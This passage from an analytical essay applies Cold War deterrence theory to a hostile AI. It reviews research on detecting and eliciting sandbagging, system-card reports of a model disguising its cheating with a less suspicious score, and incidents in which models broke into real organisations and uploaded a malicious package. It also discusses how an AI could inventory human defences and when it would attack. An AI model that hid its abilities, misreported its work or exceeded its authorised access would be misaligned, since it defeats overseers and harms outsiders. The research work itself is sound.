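If a model scores 90 percent with its password and 10 percent without it, an edit that raises the locked model's score to 86 percent recovers 95 percent of the gap. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average recovery ranged from 94 to 101 percent, about as good as retraining. A figure above 100 means the edited model scored slightly higher than it had with the password.

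Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also recovered knowledge of hazardous biology that the model was withholding, so an evaluator could in principle calibrate the method on harmless questions. But when Le and colleagues took the direction from a model they had told to do badly and applied it to one they had trained to do badly, they recovered almost nothing.

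The method failed on models with a stronger lock, which scrambles the internal state again at each step unless the password is present. Recovery was −11 percent, meaning the edit made performance slightly worse, and retraining did little better. On another group's model with this kind of lock, the edit recovered 35 percent when the researchers required coherent text. Recovery looked nearly complete when they scored only the chosen answers, but the text around those answers was gibberish.

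In a companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) bypassed that password lock in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored the traces that the password leaves inside the model and replayed them while it answered questions without the password. On the easier locks, editing a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent.

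Niyigaba and colleagues instructed larger models, of 20 to 70 billion parameters, to sandbag. Attention heads are components that pass information between words, and the researchers switched off those whose links to related heads had weakened most. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off heads at random, though the amount varied considerably between models. When the same models were trying to answer well, switching off these heads lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

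All of these experiments started with a way to make the model behave honestly, such as a password or an instruction. A system that hid its abilities for its own reasons would not come with one. Le and colleagues call this the hard part of the problem, and when they tried to unlock dangerous knowledge without using the password, recovery was only about 28 percent. Nobody has yet tested grafting on a model that began sandbagging without being trained or told to.

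### What developers found when they looked

AI companies publish system cards, which are documents about a new model's abilities and safety tests, and some now report searches for sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes one. The company had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs of refusal, deliberate error or half-hearted work. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts that scored highest. Several showed the model refusing on ethical grounds, or declining to cheat and accepting a lower test score.

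Only one case looked like sandbagging. Mythos Preview was given a machine-learning task that required predicting unseen data. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and built several solutions from them. The best had an error of almost zero, and the model reasoned that this would look suspicious. After some hesitation, it submitted one with an error of 0.89, still far better than it needed to pass. Its stated motive was to hide the cheating rather than to seem less able. A tester who saw only the final number would still have been misled about what the model had done.

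Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports a lighter check of the same kind, which found no sandbagging that would have changed the results. In the clearest case, a version of the model with its safety training removed considered giving a superficial answer to a biology task it suspected was a test, but decided against it. In a broader audit of its behaviour, Sonnet 5 remarked on being in a test in about 6 percent of transcripts, well above the rate for earlier models, but Anthropic saw only modest effects on what it did. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging.

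These results are reassuring, but they come mostly from reading transcripts, the method that cleared Cedar. Cedar had special training that, as far as anyone knows, commercial models have not had, and Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag without sometimes leaving traces. A search that finds no sandbagging is therefore evidence against it, but that evidence gets weaker as models become better at controlling what they reveal.

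In its April card, Anthropic acknowledged another gap in its testing. It had tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and the model succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic thought prompting could not raise that rate much further, but it had not tried training the model on the task, so it could not rule out a substantially higher ability. Training was the method that worked best in the auditing game, and a hostile system would have good reason to hide this skill.

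OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company said that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

### Access that no nuclear rival had

The premise that humans cannot measure an AI system's true capabilities faces a serious objection, because they own the system. AI developers can make a thousand exact copies of a model and test each one under slightly different conditions, which no American engineer could do with a Soviet missile force. They can also stop a model partway through a run, examine its internal state, change part of it and resume from the same point.

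Running as many copies makes it harder for an AI to hide its abilities, because a new copy remembers nothing of earlier tests. To sandbag successfully, thousands of copies would have to underperform by about the same amount without communicating. If some copies saw an obvious test and others saw what looked like ordinary work, a gap between their scores might reveal the sandbagging. Anthropic already builds some of its test scenarios from its staff's real coding sessions, and its probes of Sonnet 5's activations could not distinguish those scenarios from the real sessions.

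Developers can also check whether a model's written reasoning contains a hidden code. Anthropic trained one copy of the base version of Mythos Preview on reasoning from mathematics problems, and another on the same reasoning paraphrased. If the original wording had carried secret information, the second copy should have done worse. The two performed about equally well, so on those problems at least, people could probably understand most of the useful reasoning by reading it.

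As another check, developers can test the snapshots of a model that they save during training. For its biological tests of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, including snapshots of a version without safety training. Learning to hide an ability late in training would achieve little if an earlier snapshot had already shown it.

Developers also don't need a model's permission to inspect it when it runs on their own computers, whereas states in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control often turn inspectors away. In this respect humans are much better placed than either superpower was, so it would be wrong to describe the AI as simply hidden and humans as exposed.

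Having a model's weights is a smaller advantage for evaluators than it sounds, because people can copy all the weights in minutes and still not understand them. Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably read one simple fact out of a model's state, even when they had a label for it. The methods that work best don't require much understanding, but the evaluator has to know which ability to look for.

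Le and colleagues cite the view that editing a model directly gives a more cautious estimate of its limits than prompting does, perhaps even an upper bound. This is reasonable when the worry is what an ordinary user could get out of the model. If experts with full access to the internals cannot bring out an ability, someone typing requests probably can't either. The argument is weaker for what the model itself could do later, when it might have better tools, more time or many copies working together.

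Access also depends on who holds the weights. A company can retrain its own model, while an outside tester may have to rely on prompts, which worked very badly for the investigators in the auditing game. A government worried about a rival country's AI may not even be able to prompt it. If a hostile system copied itself to computers outside its developers' control, the developers could still study the version left behind, but the copy they had to deter might since have gained new tools or further training.

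## What an AI can and cannot learn about human defences

A hostile AI system could read most of what people have written about stopping one. Researchers publish methods for controlling AI, companies post their safety policies, and governments publish laws. The system could learn more by examining the software that people rely on. But some defences are secret, and others depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. The premise that an AI can inventory human defences must hold for these as well as for the public ones.

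| Kind of information | Examples | How an AI could learn it | Why it might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Laws, research papers, company safety policies | By reading | People may have changed the rule, or may not follow it |
| Discoverable | Software flaws, network layouts | By examining software or exploring a network | A search can miss things, and defenders make repairs |
| Restricted | Classified plans, offline systems | Through a leak, a break-in or a person with access | The AI may not know that the plan or system exists |
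| Not yet determined | Whether a government would shut down data centres in a crisis | Only by prediction | People may do something that nobody expected |

The case for the premise is strongest for published information. Developers train language models on much of the public web, so the training data probably includes security manuals, parliamentary hearings and papers on AI control. In 1960 American analysts had to work out how much of the Soviet countryside a passenger could see from a train, whereas an AI trying to predict how a company would respond to a dangerous model can start with the company's published policy.

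A model may retain little of a document that appeared only once in its training data, but that hardly matters if it has a search tool. A bigger limitation is that a company's policy sets out what it has promised to do, and its staff may do something else when an alarm goes off.

### Flaws the defenders had missed

AI can also find weaknesses that the defenders don't know about. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

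Mythos Preview became better at exploiting software flaws through general improvements in coding and reasoning, not because Anthropic trained it specifically to do so. The improvement was quick. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. It was also good at judging how serious flaws were. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

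In October 2026 a similar discovery disrupted part of the web. PHP is a programming language that runs on nearly 70 percent of websites. For decades it had contained two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*. Governments from the United States to Japan told companies to install the repair or consider taking their sites down. Some Wikipedia services and the message board 4chan went offline until their operators had installed it. Attackers later exploited the flaws, but the damage was limited, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

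The security company Calif had found one of the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) dates the discovery to August. The companies involved tried to keep it secret until the fix was ready, and almost succeeded.

Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of PHP's maintainers already knew of the bug. They had restricted information about it, but anyone could download and examine the code, so others could still find the bug themselves.

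These cases go further than the premise in one respect, because an AI might know things about human defences that humans do not. Similarly, during the Cold War, the US Navy sometimes understood better than Moscow how exposed Soviet submarines were.

A list of the flaws an AI has found is still far from complete. Carlini and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what people will find in the coming months. Even if an AI searches a program a thousand times and finds nothing, the program may still have flaws, just as a model that fails a test may still have the skill being tested. According to OpenAI, Calif's work with GPT-5.6 Sol identified only one of the two PHP flaws.

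Not every flaw gives an attacker a way in. Mythos Preview found one in a program that isolates customers from one another on shared cloud computers, but could not turn it into a working attack. The list also goes out of date. In September an AI could have counted both PHP flaws as weaknesses of most websites, but by the end of October this was wrong for every site that had installed the repair. An AI would have to search continually to keep the list current, much as following mobile missiles takes more than an occasional photograph.

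How much these gaps matter depends on what the AI is trying to do. It needs only one exploitable flaw to break into a company, but to attack humans without facing retaliation, it would have to find every means they had of retaliating, including any not connected to a network. Similarly, an attacker trying to prevent retaliation from missile submarines would have to find all of them.

### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

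Several accidents in 2026 showed that an AI can badly misread the systems it is working on. Anthropic's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected to the real internet.

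Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and said the models seemed to have mistaken the real organisations they attacked for part of the exercise. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and withdrew part of that explanation. OpenAI has also reported that models reached the public internet from one of Irregular's exercises, which was supposed to be isolated.

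In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for such threats. Mythos 5 mistook these real human defences for scripted actors in the exercise.

The evidence that the systems were real was not especially hard to recognise. Anthropic showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model clearly recognised such a sign only three times, or in about 1 percent of its actions.

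An unreleased research model took more care to check whether its environment was real, but still reached the wrong conclusion. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model reached the public internet. It ran experiments to find out whether this internet was real, wrote tens of thousands of words of reasoning about the results, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, mistaking them for targets set up for other competitors, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the model's deliberations, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

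Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It realised that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was allowed, because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

Mythos 5 and the research model mistook the real world for a test, whereas testers usually worry about models that recognise a test and behave differently in it. They made this mistake partly because of one false sentence in the instructions, which influenced many hours of work. When Anthropic later replayed part of the incident with a plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. No Cold War intelligence service could run a similar experiment on a rival's planners, changing what they saw and watching them decide again.

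This control has gaps, since Anthropic's models got online even though it had intended to keep them offline. People also sometimes connect models on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A system that had copied itself to other computers could choose its own sources of information. If developers routinely misled their models, the models might also stop believing true statements, including a warning meant to deter them.

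It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its surroundings were simulated when it said so. It admitted that it might be doing real harm in 13 percent of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27 percent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Tools for reading its internal state picked up hints that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where it explicitly mentioned a simulation. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, partly because such tools can produce false readings. But the company now says it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

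If Mythos 5 suspected that the internet was real, the incident is weaker evidence that AI systems misjudge their situation and stronger evidence that they can be reckless. One experiment suggests recklessness. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model then acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but went ahead with the upload about as often as before.

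These models were also trying to finish an assigned exercise. A system planning a real attack would have more reason to find out whether its environment was real. Anthropic's newer models reason in a less biased way, possibly because of changes to their training, so people shouldn't expect this kind of confusion to last. It would also make a poor defence, because an AI that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to fear real retaliation, although one that suspects a trap might hold back.

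### What people would do in a crisis

In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded the South that June, and within a week President Truman had committed American ground troops. That spring, nobody in Washington had yet decided to fight, so a spy with access to every file there would have found no such decision.

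Deterrence always depended partly on resolve, meaning the willingness to carry out a threat and accept the consequences. Satellites could not photograph resolve, and McNamara could not quantify it as he could American submarines. Governments guessed at each other's resolve from speeches, alliances and past behaviour, and sometimes guessed badly. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first had already arrived.

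An AI would also find it hard to know whether humans would carry out a threat to shut down the data centres it runs on. Hospitals, banks and power companies may use the same data centres, in which case a shutdown would hurt many people. A government's decision would depend on who was in office, how convincing the evidence was and how quickly officials could agree. The officials themselves could not be certain in advance what they would do, so the AI could not find out by stealing their documents.

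An AI could still forecast human defences well. A model trained on accounts of wars, blackouts and hostage crises has far more evidence about how humans behave than humans have about how an AI would behave, which is probably an advantage. But none of those accounts describes a war between humans and AI. Goldstein gives this lack of precedent as a reason why humans would struggle to estimate their chances, and it handicaps the AI just as much.

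Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, in which case they might not recognise a conflict until it was well under way. This makes people harder to predict, because an AI would have to forecast when they would notice as well as how they would respond.

His other point comes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that wars stay limited when both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought without attacking each other's home territory. No such convention exists for a conflict with an AI, so the AI could not look up whether people would treat an attack on a power station's computers as a crime, an accident or the start of a war.

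The incidents of 2026 have begun to show how people react to AI systems that break into real organisations. Anthropic notified those affected, published its findings and brought in METR to investigate. An AI could learn something from this about how a company handles an embarrassing accident, but little about what a government would do under attack.

### Whether to keep defences out of training data

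Developers could try to reduce what an AI knows by removing documents about defences from its training data. This would work best for details that never needed wide circulation, such as an emergency plan that had leaked onto the web. It would do little to stop an AI from finding software flaws. Carlini and colleagues tested their model on undiscovered flaws because it could not have read about them in training, and for the same reason filtering would not have stopped it from finding them. Filters also miss paraphrases, and a model with internet access can look up what its developers left out.

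The drawbacks would depend on whether developers only filtered the documents or stopped publishing them as well. With filtering alone, people could still read the research, but a model that knew nothing about defences would be less help in building them. For example, when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, which few human teams could have done.

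Secrecy would do more harm than disclosure. Outside researchers find mistakes in safety methods because the methods are published, and voters and regulators cannot hold a company to a policy they have never seen. Outsiders also cannot tell a secret defence from no defence, which is bad for both public oversight and deterrence.

So far companies have put more effort into controlling who can use their models. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners and open-source developers so they could start repairing important software. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders it trusts. These restrictions make misuse harder and give people time to fix flaws, but they don't change what the models can find out.

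Some compromises between secrecy and scrutiny already exist. Carlini and colleagues withheld certain findings but published a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so they can prove later that they had the findings at the time. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR's investigators wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with them. Under both arrangements, the public must still take someone else's word for a while, but less than it would under complete secrecy.

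The facts most worth withholding are specific ones that would help an attacker and that outsiders don't need to judge the defence, such as where an offline backup is kept or who can authorise a shutdown at night. General methods and the existence of the main defences should stay public. McNamara made a similar distinction between the number of Polaris submarines and their positions. Cryptographers go further and try to design systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A shutdown system built on that principle would lose little security if an AI learned how it worked.

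The evidence therefore better supports a weaker version of the premise. An AI may know more about human defences than humans know about its abilities, especially where those defences are published or run on widely used software. It would know less about what people had kept offline, and it could only guess at what they would decide. It would need to be right about both to be confident of escaping retaliation.

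## How one-sided knowledge changes the decision to fight

A war between humans and an AI system would destroy things that both of them want, such as data centres and power stations. If both sides could foresee how it would end, they would do better to agree on that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would destroy. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states so often fail to reach such an agreement. Part of his answer is that each side has private information about its own strength or will to fight, and has reasons to lie about it. His model can be used to test, with simple arithmetic, the premise that one-sided knowledge makes deterrence less reliable.

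### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise they can fight over it, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose that humans and an AI are in dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a stock of computing hardware. If they fight, the AI wins all of it with probability p. Fighting costs the AI a and costs humans h, whoever wins. The AI can therefore expect p − a from a war, and humans can expect 1 − p − h. In a peaceful division that gives the AI a share x, humans keep 1 − x. Both sides prefer that division to war if

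p − a < x < p + h

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, the AI prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and humans prefer giving it any share below 0.7 to fighting. If p is 0.2, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.3. A stronger AI can demand more, but as long as both sides know its strength, some deal is still better for both than war.

The costs in this model are relative to what is at stake. A side that cares little about winning has a high cost even if it expects little damage. A war that killed millions of people might do humans more harm than everything in dispute was worth, making h greater than 1.

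Goldstein applies a version of this model to humans and AI in which war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If the AI has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, fighting is worth 40 percent of the prize to each side, and both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 40 and 60 percent. Conflicting goals alone therefore do not explain a war. Goldstein expects peace only if the two sides agree on their chances of winning and can trust each other to keep a bargain.

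The model can apply even if the AI never negotiates. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, requires only that the two sides can want different things, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the division depends on what each would get without an agreement. He also points out that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were before AI existed. If p is 0.9 and each side's cost is 0.1, humans can keep at most 0.2. Deterrence is concerned with avoiding war, which is a low standard for a good outcome.

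### Disagreeing about the odds

If both people in Fearon's example are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Less extreme disagreements can also eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at p, humans put it at q, and fighting would cost them a and h respectively. The AI will accept no less than p − a, and humans will concede no more than q + h, so the range disappears once p − q exceeds the total cost, a + h. If each side's cost is 0.1, that happens when p exceeds q by more than 0.2.

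Uncertainty alone does not have this effect. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.6, and neither side has any idea which. Both would use the average, 0.4, and humans could keep the peace by offering the AI 0.3. Goldstein accepts this, so he relies on separate reasons to expect disagreement, such as differences in analysis and human overconfidence. He adds that either side may bluff, which could have an unusually large effect because humans would already be so unsure of the AI's abilities.

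Fearon would count only bluffing among the causes of war between fully rational sides. Like the economist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If two sides analyse the same evidence differently, at least one of them is reasoning imperfectly. An overconfident side is not fully rational either. Rational sides can disagree because of private information, but they could still avoid war by telling each other what they knew, so Fearon looks for what stops them.

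A weak side gains by sounding strong, so claims of strength are hard to believe. If humans gave more to any AI that claimed to be powerful, every AI would make the claim, and humans would learn nothing from it. In a simple version of the model, one side can make an announcement, without giving anything up, before the other makes its demand. Fearon proves that this announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. To be informative, a signal has to require a sacrifice that a weaker side would be unwilling to make.

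He illustrates this with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan had both advantages that people worry an AI might have. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much their own little-tested army had improved. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance of winning at about one half if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1, so Japan had reason to correct Russia's estimate. But the Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

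Not every strong side faces such a difficult choice. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. Fearon also doubts that private information about strength is the usual problem. A rational leader who met an unexpectedly firm refusal should conclude that the opponent was probably stronger than he had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their own chances. Flawed analysis, which concerns Goldstein, may therefore matter at least as much as secrecy. If past leaders are any guide, humans might not revise their estimate of an AI's strength even when its refusal should worry them.

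### When humans do not know how strong the AI is

In this example, the AI is either weak, with a 0.2 chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 0.6 chance. The AI knows which it is, but humans don't. Humans make a single offer, and the AI either accepts it or fights. If it is indifferent between the two, it accepts. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so the expected payoff from fighting is 0.1 for a weak AI and 0.5 for a strong one.

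Only two offers are worth considering, 0.1 and 0.5. An offer between them gives a weak AI more than it needs without satisfying a strong one, and an offer below 0.1 leads either type to fight.

| Humans offer the AI | If the AI is weak | If the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It accepts, and humans keep 0.5 | It accepts, and humans keep 0.5 |
| 0.1 | It accepts, and humans keep 0.9 | It fights, and humans expect 0.3 |

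Let s be the probability that the AI is strong, as far as humans can tell. The safe offer of 0.5 always leaves humans with 0.5. The low offer leaves them with an average of

0.9(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.9 − 0.6s

which is more than 0.5 whenever s is below 2/3. Humans then gamble on the low offer, and war breaks out whenever the AI turns out to be strong, so the probability of war is exactly s. If s is 0.1, the risk of war is 10 percent. If s is 0.6, humans still gamble and the risk is 60 percent. Above 2/3 they make the safe offer and the risk falls to zero.

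Neither side makes a mistake in this example. When s is 0.6, humans would expect only 0.46 if war were certain, so they would rather concede the 0.5 that a strong AI wants than fight it. They still make the low offer because it brings them 0.54 on average. War can therefore occur even when the two sides' estimates are close enough to leave a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Goldstein describes disagreement as emptying the bargaining range, but war doesn't require the range to be empty. Fey and Ramsay show that when either side can start a war on its own, war can begin even if both sides are pessimistic about winning.

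It also matters that the ignorance is one-sided. Suppose that weak and strong are equally likely:

| Who knows the AI's strength | What humans offer | Risk of war | What humans get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0.1 or 0.5, as needed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Neither side | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Only the AI | 0.1 | 50% | 0.6 |

Humans do as well when neither side knows the AI's strength as when both do. They do worse only when the AI knows its strength and they don't. The AI's average payoff is 0.3 in all three cases, so only humans are worse off when the AI alone knows.

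An AI might still be tempted to test its own strength in secret. If humans kept offering 0.3 in the belief that it was as ignorant as they were, it could accept when weak and fight for 0.5 when strong, which would raise its average to 0.4. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies this temptation in a more general model, in which one side can spend resources to learn its own strength in private before the other makes an offer. There is no war if learning takes so many resources that nobody does it, and war sometimes follows if it takes so few that the side always learns. The risk of war is highest in between, where the side making the offer cannot tell whether its opponent has learned anything.

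War can break out if humans wrongly assume that the AI knows its own strength. Suppose they offer it 0.1, which a weak AI would accept if it knew it was weak. An AI that doesn't know its strength values fighting at 0.3 on average, so it fights even if it is weak. The AI's ignorance can therefore prevent a war or cause one, depending on whether humans know about it. Developers who can see whether an AI has practised on copies of its target's software would have some idea which offer to make.

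*War Is in the Error Term* argues that conditions like Fearon's are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining an individual war is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Similarly, in Example A, when s is 0.3, the same offer leads to peace seven times in ten, and whether it does depends on the one fact that humans cannot observe. A series of peaceful settlements would therefore be weak evidence that humans had been making safe offers.

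### How an imperfect test can cause a war

Humans could test the AI before deciding what to offer it. If the test were always right, they could offer exactly enough to prevent war, but an imperfect test can make war more likely than no test at all.

Suppose that humans start out 80 percent sure that the AI is strong. Without a test they make the safe offer, and there is no war. Now give them a test that always identifies a weak AI correctly but lets a strong one pass as weak 40 percent of the time. (The 40 percent is for illustration, since measured detection rates vary widely with the model and the method.)

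In 100 such situations, 80 of the AIs are strong and 20 are weak. The test identifies 48 of the strong ones and misclassifies the other 32 as weak. Of the 52 AIs with a "weak" result, 32 are strong, so that result lowers the probability that an AI is strong from 0.8 to about 0.62. This is just under 2/3, the point below which humans gamble on a low offer. They offer 0.1 to all 52, and the 32 strong ones fight, so the test raises the risk of war from zero to 32 percent.

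Humans still choose the test because it raises their average share slightly, from 0.5 to 0.516. They keep 0.5 in 48 cases and 0.9 in 20, and they expect 0.3 in the 32 wars. They gain because they no longer give weak AIs more than is needed to keep the peace. Those AIs lose more than humans gain, and the wars destroy the difference.

Improving the test can raise the risk of war before lowering it, so a developer with a mediocre test may be in more danger than one who knows that the test is worthless. If a strong AI passes as weak more than half the time, a "weak" result is too unreliable to change the offer, and humans keep the peace. If it passes just under half the time, they start to trust the result, and the risk of war jumps to almost 40 percent. The risk then falls as the test improves, to 16 percent if one strong AI in five passes as weak, and to zero if none do.

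The result also depends on war being fairly cheap for humans. If it costs them h instead of 0.1, they gamble only when

s < 0.4 / (0.5 + h)

Once h rises above 0.15, a 62 percent chance that the AI is strong is enough to keep humans from gambling, so they make the safe offer after either test result. If h is 1, meaning that the harm from a war would equal the value of everything in dispute, they gamble only when they think the chance of a strong AI is below about 27 percent. The prospect of a terrible war makes humans more careful, but they may still gamble if a test convinces them that the AI is probably weak. The people reading the test result also may not suffer all the harm from a war. A company that counted only its own losses could rationally gamble when the public, with the same evidence, would want it to make the safe offer.

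Better testing is still useful, because only a good test lets humans avoid both wars and unnecessary concessions. In this example, it also helps to decide in advance how strong the evidence of an AI's weakness must be before anyone acts on it. If humans had good reason to think the AI was strong, a test that found nothing would not be enough evidence to treat it as weak.

This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone. In the example, a strong AI gets 0.5 whether humans make the safe offer or it fights, so it has no reason to pretend to be weak. The misses could all come from poor elicitation. An AI that expected to grow stronger might have other reasons to hide its strength.

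### When the AI knows the defences

The other half of the asymmetry is the AI's knowledge of human defences. In this example, the AI already holds 0.3 of what is in dispute and is deciding whether to attack for the rest. Fighting lowers its expected payoff by 0.15. If human defences are weak, its chance of winning is 0.7, so an attack is worth 0.55. If they are strong, its chance is 0.1, so an attack is worth −0.05. The AI would therefore like to attack only if the defences are weak.

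Suppose first that weak and strong defences are equally likely and the AI can't tell which it faces. Its average chance of winning is 0.4, so an attack is worth 0.25, less than the 0.3 it already has, and it stays at peace. If it can survey the defences, it attacks if they are weak, so the risk of war rises from zero to 50 percent.

Now suppose that the defences are weak with probability 0.7. An AI that can't tell whether they are weak has an average chance of winning of 0.52, so attacking is worth 0.37 and it attacks every time, even when the defences are strong. An AI that has surveyed the defences attacks only when they are weak.

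| Chance that defences are weak | Risk of war if the AI cannot tell | Risk of war if it knows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% |

The switch between the two cases comes when the AI thinks there is a 7/12 chance, or about 58 percent, that human defences are weak. Below that threshold, the AI's doubt protects people with weak defences, much as American doubt once protected a Soviet Union with very few long-range missiles. Above it, people with strong defences can't deter the AI, because it assumes their defences are probably weak. An inventory of human defences would therefore prevent bluffing but make real strength credible. Whether that is good for humans depends on how strong their defences are.

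An incomplete survey can be more dangerous than a complete one. In the earlier case with even odds, imagine that the AI's survey records 30 percent of the strong defences as weak, perhaps because people kept them offline. In 100 cases, the survey would list 65 defences as weak, of which 50 were weak and 15 were strong. The AI would attack all 65, because about 77 percent of them would be weak. The 15 hidden defences would probably defeat the AI, but they would not have deterred it. Humans would deter the AI better by letting it discover that these defences exist while keeping their details secret.

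So far humans have had no chance to respond. Suppose that a war would cost them 0.25, enough that they would not want to start one even with strong defences. If they know that their defences are weak and that the AI knows it, they can give it slightly more than 0.55 and keep almost 0.45, whereas a war would leave them with only 0.05 on average. With full knowledge on both sides, humans would then lose part of what they hold, but there would be no war.

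Humans can't make this concession if the AI knows about a hole in their defences that they don't, such as a software flaw like those that went unnoticed in PHP for decades. As in example A, they would be guessing whether the AI was strong, but here its strength would come from their own mistakes. With these numbers, they would concede nothing if they thought the chance of such a hole was below about 38 percent, and the AI would attack if the hole existed. Finding their own weaknesses before the AI does would therefore help humans bargain as well as defend themselves.

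### Why states keep each other guessing

In both examples, one side lacks information from the start. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, examine how that uncertainty could arise. In their models, neither state starts with a secret. Each invests in military capacity and then bargains with the other, and if bargaining fails, the outcome of the war depends on those investments. Across a large class of such models, the states have reasons to keep each other uncertain about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

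A version of example B shows how such uncertainty can arise without either side trying to confuse the other. Suppose that strong defences cost humans 0.1 to build, a war would cost them 0.25 as before, and the AI cannot see whether they have built the defences. If humans always built them, the AI would learn never to attack, and humans would be tempted to save the money. If humans never built them, the AI would attack, and humans would wish they had built them. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium humans leave their defences weak seven times in twelve and the AI attacks one time in six. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do.

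If the AI could see the defences, humans would always build them and the AI would never attack, leaving humans with a payoff of 0.6 after subtracting the cost of the defences. If it can't see them, humans average about 0.59 and face a one-in-six chance of war. With these numbers, humans do slightly better when the AI can see their defences. They then have a reason to build good ones, because they can no longer rely on the AI's uncertainty.

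Lindsey (2016), in a dissertation on intelligence and diplomacy, shows that governments often keep quiet about themselves and pass up chances to learn more about their opponents. Uncertainty can therefore still lead to war even when governments are able to collect information. An AI that could read every published security policy might likewise not look for the defences that mattered most.

### What the examples take for granted

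The arithmetic assumes that each side is rational, acts as a single decision-maker and is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result. Some conclusions depend on these assumptions much more than others do.

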